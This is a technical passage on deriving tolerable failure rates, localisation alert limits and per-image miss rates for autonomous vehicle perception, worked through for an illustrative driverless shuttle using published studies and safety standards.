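The paper's text gives the overall factor as 0.176, but that is the value for the middle speed range alone. The products add up to 0.199, and dividing a rate of one severe collision per 10⁶ hours by this sum gives the paper's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour.

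The situation factor is given to three digits, but it is less certain than that. *MTBF Model for AVs* cites another motorway study that put the probability of a relevant situation at about 45%, which would lower the permitted miss rate to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The speed distribution in HighD also kept changing as the researchers added recordings, so 150 hours were too few to represent German motorways. An automated vehicle that keeps a longer distance than human drivers do would also get into fewer dangerous situations.

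The multiplication assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous traffic than elsewhere. Heavy spray from a truck could both hide a braking car and make it harder to stop, in which case the real collision rate would be higher than the product. Developers who count only misses that occurred in dangerous traffic must leave out the situation factor, or they will apply it twice.

The researchers also used the model in reverse, to estimate a collision rate from measured detection errors. They ran PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on 25,200 frames from the Lyft dataset, and it made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Over the 5,040-second recording, that is 12.1 missed frames per hour, although the paper prints it as 12.1 errors per second. Combined with the traffic data, this rate gives a severe collision about every 0.4 hours.

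That result is weak evidence about real vehicles, because PointPillars is a research network working with a single sensor and the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary. They also counted each frame as a new situation. Counting the three misses as three events instead lowers the rate to 2.1 per hour and lengthens the interval between collisions to about 2.3 hours. A rate of 2.1 per hour is still more than 400,000 times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

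In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) add the duration of hazards and misses to this approach. They also conclude that the tolerable rate of perception failures is higher than the tolerable rate of crashes, because many failures occur in traffic where they cause no harm.

Both models depend on how well the rest of the vehicle works. *MTBF Model for AVs* leaves out planning errors on the grounds that a rule-based safety check can catch them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens if planning errors are not caught. The probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.001 when perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and planning was perfect, compared with 0.012 when perception was perfect and planning failed at a rate of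 10⁻⁵ during hazards.

The two experiments are not directly comparable because one varies a probability per hazard and the other a failure rate over time. The perception experiment also assumes that the car soon notices every hazard it initially misses. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep a substantial share of the harm budget for planning.

### Dividing the budget down to single sensors

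*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the division to the separate networks that process camera and lidar data. It starts from a tolerable rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which an earlier thesis derived from American accident figures.

Yu and colleagues first set limits on errors in the position and speed of detected vehicles. In their most demanding case, a car at 130 km/h approaches another at 80 km/h. If the system misjudges the distance by 17 m, the cars can collide with a speed difference of 50 km/h, which they treat as the most severe acceptable collision. *MTBF Model for AVs* classes any collision above 30 km/h as severe, so by that standard the 17 m limit is too generous. Yu and colleagues also reserve none of the injury budget for errors beyond the limit, assuming that the finished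 system will stay within it.

For missed vehicles, Yu and colleagues set a separate limit for each distance, because a nearby vehicle leaves less time to recover. They simulated misses in HighD traffic, counted how many led to a collision, and then looked for the set of limits that needed the least test driving. For a miss lasting one second, the limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 m and 1.6 × 10⁻³ per hour between 175 and 200 m. A single limit for all distances would be either too lax close to the car or needlessly strict far away.

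Yu and colleagues divide the limit between sensors using *Shapley values*, a game-theory method for sharing out a joint result. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds across all possible teams. Here the players are the errors of the camera and lidar networks, and the result is the performance of a tracking program that combines the networks' outputs. The researchers replaced more and more of the errors with correct answers, observed how the tracker improved, and fitted a linear model to the results. The tracker's miss rate depended almost eight times as strongly on lidar misses as on camera misses. The final requirements list a miss rate of 3.49% for the lidar network and 9.67% for the camera network.

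Developers can use these percentages to decide which network to improve first, but the percentages do not show that the vehicle meets its hourly limit. The tracker initially missed 4.8% of objects, and the linear model extrapolates from that rate to a limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, about 8,000 times lower. Failures that rare are likely to come from conditions that blind both sensors at once, and Yu and colleagues leave such shared causes to future research.

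Their final check also mixes units. They report 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ missed frames per frame and conclude that this meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, which their earlier calculation gives per hour. The reported rate is the larger number even before conversion, and at 10 frames a second it would mean about five missed frames per hour. A single missed frame is also not the same as a one-second miss, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the requirement.

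### What the safety standards supply

IEC 61508 comes closest of the standards to giving a permitted failure rate. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SIL), each corresponding to a range of dangerous failure rates.

| Level | Per demand | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

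The developer still has to calculate the permitted rate before looking up the level. The level does not supply a statistical test for software, and Werling and colleagues point out that engineers have no generally accepted way to measure software reliability.

ISO 26262 sets numerical limits only for random hardware failures and does not calculate how to divide a harm budget. Instead, developers grade each hazard by how often the situation arises, how easily people can control it and how badly it can injure them. They then use a table to convert the grades into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D.

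These schemes can diverge widely, as they do for BMW's partially blocked lane. This situation arises once in 50 hours, so the "per hour" column of IEC 61508 applies. The "per demand" column is only for demands that arise at most once a year, and its strictest limit is 20 times the permitted failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per event. The permitted rate is 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. ISO 26262 rates the same hazard ASIL B, its second-lowest level, partly because the situation is rare. In the approximate comparison by Reid and colleagues, ASIL B corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, at least ten times the rate permitted here.

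ISO 13849, which manufacturers use for the safety controls of machinery, including industrial robots, defines *performance levels* from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, such as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for level d. As in ISO 26262, designers choose the level by grading the severity of injury, the exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. The level sets a failure limit for a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone enters its work area, but doesn't specify how often a network may overlook the person.

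ISO 21448 addresses perception errors directly, but Putze and colleagues found that none of its mandatory clauses on risk evaluation and testing requires a number, so developers may assess every risk in words. The initial assessment covers only whether harm is possible and whether people can generally control the situation, not how often the situation occurs.

ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers training data, development tools and testing in more detail. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that developers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to derive error rates for the network. Since neither standard explains how to derive them for a vehicle without an attentive driver, developers have to divide the harm budget themselves and defend that division in their safety case.

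### The shuttle's shares

The shuttle's budget of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour has three parts. All the figures are illustrative.

| Function | Serious injuries per hour | Assumptions | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 injury per 100 undetected excursions | 10⁻⁶ excursions per hour |
| Obstacle detection | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 encounters per hour, 0.2 injuries per unbraked collision | 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter |
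| Everything else | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Separate for each function | Separate for each function |

An *excursion* is a period when the position error exceeds the alert limit and the system raises no alarm. The shuttle needs its position all the time, so the share of time in the continuous formula is 1. One excursion in ten might end in a collision, and one such collision in ten might seriously injure someone. The permitted rate is then 10⁻⁸ ÷ (1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶ excursions per hour.

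The detection budget uses the formula for short events. Once every ten hours, a pedestrian or cyclist enters the shuttle's path and the shuttle must brake to avoid hitting them. If one unbraked collision in five causes a serious injury, the permitted miss probability is 4 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 1 × 0.2) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The detection requirements need to convert this into a limit on misses per image.

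Everything else includes planning, brakes, computers, doors and false alarms. *MTBF Model for AVs* could neglect false alarms because it dealt with motorways, where only a long, hard and unnecessary stop was likely to cause a severe rear-end collision. But the shuttle may carry standing passengers, who can fall during any sudden stop. That risk and the planning failures that Popov and colleagues simulated are good reasons to reserve half the budget for everything else.

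At these rates, the fleet of a thousand shuttles, operating 4 million hours a year, would have about four undetected excursions and 0.8 missed encounters a year. If every function used its full share of the harm budget, the fleet would cause 0.4 serious injuries a year, or two in five years.

The shuttle's localisation limit is a hundred times looser than the 10⁻⁸ per hour in Reid and colleagues, although both calculations assume one case of harm per hundred failures. Three differences multiply to give that factor. At 22 miles an hour, Reid and colleagues' target for fatal crashes is about 23 times stricter than the shuttle's target for serious injuries. They also allocate 5% of the total to localisation, compared with 10% for the shuttle, and their rounding tightens the limit by a further factor of 2.2.

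### Which assumption matters most

In both formulas, a tenfold error in any factor changes the answer tenfold, so the most important assumption is the one developers know least precisely. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at the shuttle's values. The ranges are illustrative.

| Assumption | Value used | Possible range | Permitted failures over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
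| Injuries per excursion | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Localisation's share | 10% | 5% to 20% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Encounters per hour | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter |
| Injuries per unbraked collision | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter |
| Detection's share | 40% | 20% to 60% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter |

The choice of shares can change a limit by a factor of three or four, but the number of injuries per excursion and the number of encounters per hour can each change it by a factor of a hundred.

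Developers can measure the encounter rate by having a human drive the route. At 0.1 encounters per hour, 1,000 hours would yield about 100 encounters, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. They need to define an encounter before they start counting. If they also count pedestrians who merely walk close to the kerb, they might record 10 encounters per hour, of which only one in a hundred would end in a collision without braking. The permitted miss probability is still 2 × 10⁻⁶ if they include that factor of 0.01, but omitting it gives the network a target of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is a hundred times too strict.

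A further error arises if misses are more common where collisions are more harmful, because multiplying the averages then underestimates the injury rate. Suppose half the encounters happen at night. The network misses 1 × 10⁻⁶ of pedestrians by day and 3 × 10⁻⁶ at night, and an unbraked collision causes 0.1 serious injuries by day and 0.3 at night. The averages equal the shuttle's values, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.2, but the true injury rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 25% over budget. Werling and colleagues recommend dividing such a scenario into smaller ones or using cautious estimates.

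The number of injuries per excursion is the hardest quantity to estimate, so it matters most. At the permitted rate, a single shuttle would have one excursion in a million hours, so road trials cannot show how often excursions injure people. Developers can instead add position errors to a simulation of the route and count the collisions. The result will depend on how much oncoming traffic they simulate and whether they let obstacle detection stop the shuttle in time. If detection prevents nine collisions in ten, the permitted excursion rate rises tenfold. This holds only if whatever caused the position error, such as a dirty camera, has not also disabled the detector.

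## Setting the limit on localisation error

The shuttle's localisation error may exceed the alert limit undetected at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour. The alert limit, in metres, depends on the size of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the margin the designer must reserve for other errors.

### The room in a lane

On a straight road, a vehicle in the middle of its lane has the same clearance on both sides:

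clearance = (lane width − vehicle width) / 2

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) uses this formula for a network that steers a simulated Tesla. The car is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors, and the lane is 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.668 m on each side.

A bend leaves less room, because a straight vehicle cuts across the curve. Reid and colleagues calculate how much less by fitting a rectangular box into a curved lane. The middle of the box's inner side touches the inner edge of the lane, and its two outer corners touch the outer edge. If the lane has width w and its centre line has radius r, Pythagoras' theorem gives the greatest width x of a box of length y:

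x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r

The vehicle has to stay inside the box, so the lateral alert limit is half the difference between the widths of the box and the vehicle, and the longitudinal limit is half the difference between their lengths. A longer box has to be narrower, so allowing more longitudinal error tightens the lateral limit.

For freeways, Reid and colleagues assume 3.6 m lanes, bends with a radius of 150 m and the largest standard American passenger vehicle, 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long. They choose a longitudinal limit of 1.5 m so that the vehicle can still find its exit. The box is then 8.8 m long:

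x = √(151.8² − 4.4²) + 1.8 − 150 ≈ 3.54 m

lateral limit = (3.54 − 2.1) / 2 = 0.72 m

The limit would be 0.75 m in a straight lane, so the bend reduces it by only 3 cm. The reduction is much larger on local streets, with 3.0 m lanes and a radius of 20 m. Forward errors matter as much as sideways ones in a right-angle turn, so Reid and colleagues set both limits to 0.33 m. In a straight lane of the same width, the sideways limit would be 0.45 m.

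### The share lost to heading error

A vehicle can know exactly where its centre is and still put a front corner over the line, if the direction it reports differs from the direction it faces. Reid and colleagues therefore require that

δ(lat) + (δ(lon) + l/2) × δψ + δ(vert) × δθ ≤ lateral alert limit

Here δ(lat), δ(lon) and δ(vert) are the largest sideways, forward and vertical position errors, l is the length of the vehicle, δψ is the heading error and δθ is the error in roll, the sideways tilt. Both angles are in radians. On a freeway, the permitted forward and vertical errors add up to about half a vehicle length. If the two angular errors have the same limit, the formula shortens to

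δ(lat) + l × δψ ≤ lateral alert limit

A heading error of 1.5° (0.026 radians) uses 5.8 × 0.026 = 0.15 m of the margin and leaves 0.57 m for the sideways position error. On local streets the heading limit is 0.5°, which uses about 0.04 m by the full formula.

| | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral limit for all errors | 0.72 m | 0.33 m |
| Share for heading error | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
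| Left for position error | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Corresponding accuracy at 95% | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |

Reid and colleagues use "alert limit" for the figures both before and after they subtract the heading share, so anyone who borrows one should check which it is. The figures also depend on the vehicle. For a mid-size car, the limits after the subtraction are 0.72 m on freeways and 0.44 m on local streets.

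Obstacle detection may need a tighter heading limit than staying in the lane does. The vehicle has to work out which lane another car is in, and a heading error of 1.5° shifts the estimated position of a car 100 m ahead sideways by 2.6 m, most of a lane's width. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the heading error of its driverless trucks to 0.3°, which reduces the shift to 0.5 m. It also limits the forward error to 0.50 m, compared with the 1.5 m that Reid and colleagues considered sufficient for finding an exit.

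### Steering, the map and the shuttle's limit

The limits in Reid and colleagues concern whether a vehicle can determine that it is in its lane. They leave no margin for steering error and assume that the map is correct. A vehicle that allowed the whole 0.57 m for localisation error would have to drive exactly along the middle of its lane. The shuttle's budget, which uses illustrative figures, subtracts localisation, steering and map errors from the clearance.

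| | Metres |
|---|---|
| Clearance on each side: (3.0 − 2.0) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Steering error | −0.15 |
| Map error | −0.05 |
| Effect of heading error | −0.02 |
| **Lateral alert limit** | **0.28** |

The heading share assumes a forward error of up to 0.50 m and a heading error of up to 0.4°, or 0.007 radians, which gives (0.50 + 2.4) × 0.007 = 0.02 m. The calculation omits the roll term because the route has no bridges or stacked roads and the shuttle does not need a height estimate.

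In a 3.0 m lane, a bend with a 20 m radius reduces the clearance from 0.50 m to 0.40 m, and the same deductions leave only 0.18 m for localisation. A lane 3.2 m wide restores the full clearance. Roads with tight curves usually have wider lanes, so the shuttle's budget assumes that its route does too. Where a bend lacks the extra width, the operator can set a smaller alert limit for it. Reid and colleagues suggest storing such local requirements in the map.

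The steering share covers the distance between the path the shuttle plans and the path it follows. *DRT&R* (2026) gives an idea of how large that distance can be. A robot using radar to retrace a learned route had a root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large errors more weight) of 6.2 cm over 6.5 km. If such errors followed a bell curve, they would exceed 0.15 m about 1.6% of the time. The shuttle would need to steer more accurately than that robot, or its designers would have to enlarge the steering share and shrink the alert limit.

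Small steering errors grow quickly. A constant error turns the vehicle a little further each second, so its sideways offset increases with the square of the time:

offset ≈ v² × Δδ × T² / (2L)

where v is the speed, Δδ the error in the angle of the front wheels, T the time for which it lasts and L the distance between the axles. *Testing Between the Test Cases* estimates that a systematic error lasts 1.85 s in its simulated car before the car's own corrections take effect. If the same time applied to the shuttle, with 3 m between its axles, an error of only 0.15° would use up the whole 0.15 m at 10 m/s. At half the speed the offset would be a quarter as large, so slowing down is an effective way to save steering budget in a narrow street.

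Designers can treat the steering share as a fixed allowance because the shuttle can measure steering error while it drives. It compares its reported position with its planned path and can slow down or stop if the gap exceeds 0.15 m. It has no such check on the error in the reported position, so that error needs a limit on its probability as well as its size.

The map share covers lane edges that the map shows in slightly the wrong place. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, treat this error as random and independent of the localisation error. The variances then add:

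σ(total)² = σ(localisation)² + σ(map)²

where σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. They give each half of the variance, so each gets the total limit divided by √2. A total of 0.58 m on freeways becomes 0.41 m for localisation and 0.41 m for the map. If both errors ever reached those limits in the same direction, they would add up to 0.82 m, although with independent random errors this would be extremely rare.

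Map errors do not fit the assumption of randomness well. If the map shows a kerb 5 cm out of place, it is wrong by the same 5 cm every time the shuttle passes, so the shuttle's error budget subtracts the map's share in full. This protects the shuttle only while the road stays as it was when mapped. Cheng and colleagues, who update their maps daily, describe repaving that moved the painted lane markings and mowing that lowered the roadside terrain by up to a metre.

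Meeting the forward limit requires frequent position updates. At 10 updates a second, the shuttle travels 1 m between updates, twice its forward limit of 0.50 m. Reid and colleagues recommend that a vehicle travel no more than about a tenth of its forward limit between updates, which for the shuttle means about 200 updates a second. Lidar and satellite receivers typically deliver 10 to 20 a second, so motion sensors have to fill the gaps.

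### Limits in other kinds of transport

Ships, aircraft and trains had numerical limits on position error long before cars did. The table below combines the figures that Reid and colleagues collected with the results for cars.

| Operation | Accuracy at 95% | Alert limit | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea or near the coast | 10 m | 25 m | 10⁻⁵ per 3 hours |
| Ship in port | 1 m | 2.5 m | 10⁻⁵ per 3 hours |
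| Aircraft approach, down to 61 m above the runway (vertical) | 4 m | 35 m | 10⁻⁷ per 150 s |
| Aircraft landing on instruments (vertical) | 2.9 m | 5 m | 10⁻⁹ per 150 s |
| Train, position along the track | – | 20 m | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Train, choice between parallel tracks | – | 2.5 m | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Supervised car keeping its lane on a freeway | 0.16 m | 0.41 m | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Driverless car on a freeway | 0.20 m | 0.57 m | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
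| Driverless car on a local street | 0.10 m | 0.29 m | 10⁻⁸ per hour |

Cars have unusually small alert limits. Railways require a lower failure rate than Reid and colleagues do for cars, but a train's localisation only has to identify which track it is on, and the rails steer it. A driverless car needs an alert limit about a tenth of that for a ship in port, and has to meet it while moving several times faster.

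The figures for the supervised car come from Reid, Neish and Manning. They permit a hundred times as many failures as for a driverless car because they require the automation only to match a human driver's failure rate, and they assume that the supervising driver will catch 60% of its failures. The supervised car's alert limit is nevertheless smaller, 0.41 m instead of 0.57 m, because part of the allowable error is allocated to the map. Supervision does not raise the limit because it does not change the car's width. A driver-assistance feature that only needs to know which lane the car is in can have a limit of 1.11 m.

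Trucks have less room in a lane than cars do. Cheng and colleagues set a lateral limit of 0.20 m, based on the widths of the lane and the truck. A truck 2.6 m wide centred in a 3.6 m lane has 0.5 m of clearance on each side, so their limit leaves 0.3 m for steering error and everything else.

The same subtraction works off the road. A warehouse robot 0.8 m wide in an aisle of 1.2 m has 0.20 m on each side. If it has to line up with a charging plug that tolerates 2 cm, the plug sets the limit at that spot. A drone needs a clearance in all three directions and a larger steering share, since wind pushes it off its path. (These dimensions are illustrative.)

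### From a hard limit to everyday accuracy

Engineers cannot observe an event that should happen once in a hundred million hours, but they can measure accuracy at 95% in an afternoon, so Reid and colleagues convert the error limit into a 95% accuracy. They assume that errors follow a Gaussian distribution with no bias, in which 95% of errors are smaller than 1.96σ and all but one in 10⁸ are smaller than 5.73σ. The ratio is 5.73 / 1.96 = 2.92, so a limit of 0.57 m becomes an accuracy of 0.20 m at 95%. They describe this as an approximation and note that real errors may not be Gaussian.

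The calculation also treats a probability per hour as the probability for a single sample, although the error could exceed the limit at many moments in an hour. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, warn that the risk at one moment and the risk over an operation need matching definitions, and that the relationship between them depends on how errors persist over time. If an error typically lasts ten seconds, giving 360 independent samples an hour, each sample may exceed the limit with a probability of 10⁻⁸ / 360 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The limit then lies at about 6.7σ instead of 5.73σ, and the required accuracy tightens from 0.20 m to 0.17 m.

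The shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per sample, which corresponds to about 5.9σ. Its alert limit of 0.28 m therefore requires a σ of 4.7 cm, or an accuracy of 0.28 × 1.96 / 5.9 ≈ 0.09 m at 95%. This is close to the strictest requirement that Saleh and colleagues report for vehicles that coordinate their manoeuvres, which is 0.15 m at 3σ, or a σ of 5 cm.

The number of independent samples in a period is hard to determine. Engineers often estimate it by dividing the length of the period by the time for which errors typically persist. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Dunik and Orejas, 2024) shows that this shortcut gives too low a number for false alarms in satellite navigation. Errors there persist for about 100 s, so the shortcut counts 100 one-second samples as one independent sample. In the paper's calculation, with a false-alarm probability of one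 in a million per sample, they behaved like about 18 independent samples. Undetected position errors are a different event, but they also involve a persistent error crossing a threshold, so the shortcut is probably too optimistic for them too.

For a Gaussian, fortunately, the count makes little difference.

| Independent samples per hour | Multiple of σ at 10⁻⁶ per hour | Accuracy the shuttle needs at 95% |
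|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.11 m |
| 360 | 5.9 | 0.09 m |
| 36,000 (every update) | 6.7 | 0.08 m |

Because the tail of a Gaussian falls so steeply, allowing for a hundred times as many chances to fail tightens the accuracy requirement by only a centimetre. The same steepness makes the conversion risky, because a small improvement in ordinary accuracy looks like a very large gain in safety. If σ fell from 4.7 cm to 4.0 cm, the calculated excursion rate would drop by a factor of more than 500, but engineers should not believe that reduction without evidence about the large errors.

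The established transport modes also depart from a Gaussian ratio. With Gaussian errors, the alert limit would be about 2.2 to 3.1 times the 95% accuracy at their permitted failure rates. The ratio in the table is 2.5 for ships, but 8.8 for the aircraft approach and 1.7 for the instrument landing. An aircraft with Gaussian errors that only just met the accuracy requirement for landing would exceed its alert limit far too often. Aviation sets the accuracy requirement and the alert limit separately, and a system has to meet both.

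### Heavy tails and overbounding

Real localisation errors often have *heavy tails*, which means that large errors are much more common than a Gaussian with the same σ would predict. The trucks of Cheng and colleagues, for example, use a system that matches lidar data to a map by conventional statistics, without a neural network. On ordinary stretches of highway, its root-mean-square sideways error was 0.022 m and its largest was 0.179 m, about eight times as much. If the errors were Gaussian, one that large would occur about once in 10¹⁵ samples, or once in hundreds of thousands of years at 100 samples a second.

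This is probably because the recordings mix easy and difficult stretches, each with its own spread of errors. The system stayed within its 0.20 m limit by only 2 cm, although a Gaussian calculation would have put the limit at 9σ. A version that used only the texture of the road surface had the same average sideways error and an average forward error of just 0.067 m. But its forward error reached 0.653 m, beyond the 0.50 m limit, and it failed in 4 of 15 recordings. Lane markings on a highway look much the same from one stretch to the next, so they are little help in working out how far along the road the truck is.

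Satellite navigation engineers deal with heavy tails by *overbounding*. They replace the real error distribution with a simpler one that is never more optimistic. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, give the definition for errors that are symmetric around zero with a single peak:

F(bound)(x) ≥ F(error)(x) on the lower half of the distribution

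F(bound)(x) ≤ F(error)(x) on the upper half

Here F(x) is the probability of an error smaller than x, counting errors to the left as negative. The probability of an error larger than any given distance must be at least as high under the bound as under the real distribution. The usual bound is a Gaussian with σ increased until this is true for every distance.

Suppose, for illustration, that the trucks' largest error, 0.179 m, was one of 10,000 independent samples. In a Gaussian distribution, one sample in 10,000 falls more than 3.89σ from the mean, so the bound's σ must be at least 0.179 / 3.89 = 0.046 m, twice the measured value. At the shuttle's 5.9σ, this bound is 0.27 m, just inside the 0.28 m alert limit. A localiser with these errors would therefore only just qualify for the shuttle, even though its 95% accuracy is about 0.04 m, less than half the 0.09 m that the Gaussian conversion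 seemed to allow.

Overbounding makes the protection level higher than it needs to be most of the time, which reduces availability, because a σ large enough for the rare errors exaggerates the common ones. Li and colleagues reduce this excess by using a Cauchy distribution for the small errors and a Gaussian for the tails. In their tests, this lowered the average vertical protection level by 15% for symmetric errors. For asymmetric errors, the average level was 47% lower than with a widely used method that shifts one Gaussian to each side.

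Overbounds of this kind can also be combined. A satellite receiver calculates its position from several distance measurements. If each measurement error has a valid bound, the combined bounds also cover the position error, because that error is, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of independent measurement errors. When a neural network turns an image directly into a position, there is no such sum, so its designers have to bound the position error itself, using data that cover the conditions on the route.

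### Errors of a different kind

An overbound doesn't help when a network occasionally picks the wrong place altogether. Visual place recognition may confuse two streets that look alike, and the error is then the distance between them, regardless of the network's usual precision. In one set of place-recognition results, without any attack, the median error was 1 m and the largest was 2,993 m. If an error that large occurred once in 10,000 samples, a Gaussian bound would need a σ of about 770 m, which is too wide for the shuttle ever to operate.

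The accuracy at 95% also does not measure how often such mistakes occur. Suppose the shuttle's network picks the wrong street in one of 100,000 independent samples and its error is otherwise Gaussian with a σ of 4.7 cm. Its accuracy at 95% is still the required 0.09 m. But at 360 samples an hour, it picks the wrong street about once in 280 hours. Without an alarm, that is 3,600 times the permitted excursion rate. Improving the ordinary accuracy to 1 cm would not change this rate.

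The solution is to give wrong matches their own probability. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, do this for aircraft that find their position from a camera image of the runway. A neural network locates known points, such as the runway's corners, and reports an uncertainty for each. The Gaussian describes only its normal errors. A mislabelled corner or a misidentified runway edge counts as a fault, and the calculation adds up the risk from every type of fault, weighted by how often it occurs. For the shuttle, with a single type of fault, the requirement for each independent sample would be

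P(normal) × P(error beyond 0.28 m, no alarm | normal) + P(wrong place) × P(no alarm | wrong place) ≤ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹

Designers could give each term half of the permitted risk. The required accuracy for normal errors would stay at about 0.09 m, since halving a Gaussian tail takes only a small change in σ. The other half of the risk would allow 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ undetected wrong matches per sample. If a monitor caught 999 out of 1,000 wrong matches, the network could pick the wrong place 1.4 times in a million samples. That requirement is still demanding, but developers can work on it directly by removing look-alike places from the map or comparing the result with the distance the wheels have travelled.

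Yan and colleagues point out that engineers can carry out an integrity calculation correctly and still get a result that barely reflects the real operation if they leave out a relevant fault or a link between two errors. If the shuttle's designers forget that roadworks can make the map wrong, their calculation gives that failure a probability of zero.

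## Setting the limit on missed obstacles

The shuttle may miss at most one in 500,000 (2 × 10⁻⁶) of the pedestrians and cyclists who enter its path. Its developers train and test the detection network on single images, so they need to know how many images each encounter provides and how misses in successive images are related.

### Images before the last braking point

The stopping distance is the distance travelled before the brakes act plus the braking distance:

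v × t + v² / (2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. If the shuttle detects a person in its path later than this, it can only reduce the speed of the impact. When it reacts d metres too late, it hits the person at √(2ad). If it reacts one metre late, which is a delay of one image, it hits the person at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h). If it reacts five metres late, the impact speed is 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The first metre has such a large effect because a braking vehicle loses its last 10 km/h within the final metre.

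Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, give a formula for the number of images that a system is certain to receive in time:

k = r × f / v, rounded down

where r is the length of the stretch in which the vehicle can still react in time and f is the number of images per second. If a pedestrian is visible from 40 m, r is 40 − 17.5 = 22.5 m and the shuttle receives 22 images. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until 20 m, it receives only two.

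Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance and provides more images per metre. At 5 m/s the shuttle stops in 5.6 m, and a pedestrian who appears at 20 m is in view for 28 images before the last braking point. No network can prevent a collision with someone who steps out 10 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s. The planning software has to address that risk by choosing a lower speed beside parked cars, and the operator should not count such cases as detection failures.

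### From encounters to images

Suppose that misses in different images are independent and that one detection is enough to make the shuttle brake. The network then fails only if it misses all 22 images, so the permitted miss rate p follows from

p²² = 2 × 10⁻⁶, which gives p = 0.55

A network could miss the pedestrian in more than half of the images and still meet the limit. If the software needs three detections before it brakes, the permitted miss rate is 42%. The table gives the corresponding rates for pedestrians who become visible later.

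| First visible at | Images in time | Permitted miss rate, one detection needed | Permitted miss rate, three detections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 22 | 55% | 42% |
| 30 m | 12 | 34% | 18% |
| 25 m | 7 | 15% | 4% |
| 20 m | 2 | 0.14% | Cannot be met |

These rates are far too high, because successive images show the same person in the same clothes against nearly the same background. At the other extreme, if a network that misses a pedestrian in one image misses that pedestrian in every image, the limit per image is 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same as the limit per encounter.

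Vaicenavicius and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of a collision from each of the two extremes. If one detection is enough, this probability cannot exceed the lowest miss probability among the k images, however the misses depend on one another. The shuttle would therefore be certain to meet its limit if the network missed no more than 2 × 10⁻⁶ of pedestrians in its best image, probably one of the last, when the person looks largest. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is the product of all the miss probabilities. Since errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, Vaicenavicius and colleagues regard this product as the most favourable result a developer can reasonably hope for and use it only to prove that a system is unsafe. For a network that misses 10% of pedestrians in every image, the bounds are 10⁻¹ and 10⁻²², so the miss rate per image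 alone gives almost no information about whether the shuttle meets its limit.

Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. A simple model divides people into a share s whom the network never detects and a remainder whom it misses independently with probability q per image:

misses per encounter = s + (1 − s) × q²²

Suppose that q is 10% and that the network never detects one person in 1,000, perhaps because they are carrying something that hides their outline. The second term is negligible, so the network misses one person in 1,000, 500 times the limit. Yet these people account for only about 1% of all missed images. Reducing q from 10% to 1% would improve the score per image about ninefold but would not change the number of missed people.

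The failure rate thus cannot be lower than the share of people who are never detected, and for the shuttle this share has to be below 2 × 10⁻⁶. To estimate it, developers need to count people instead of images. A million test images of the same 5,000 people give only 5,000 chances to find someone the network never detects.

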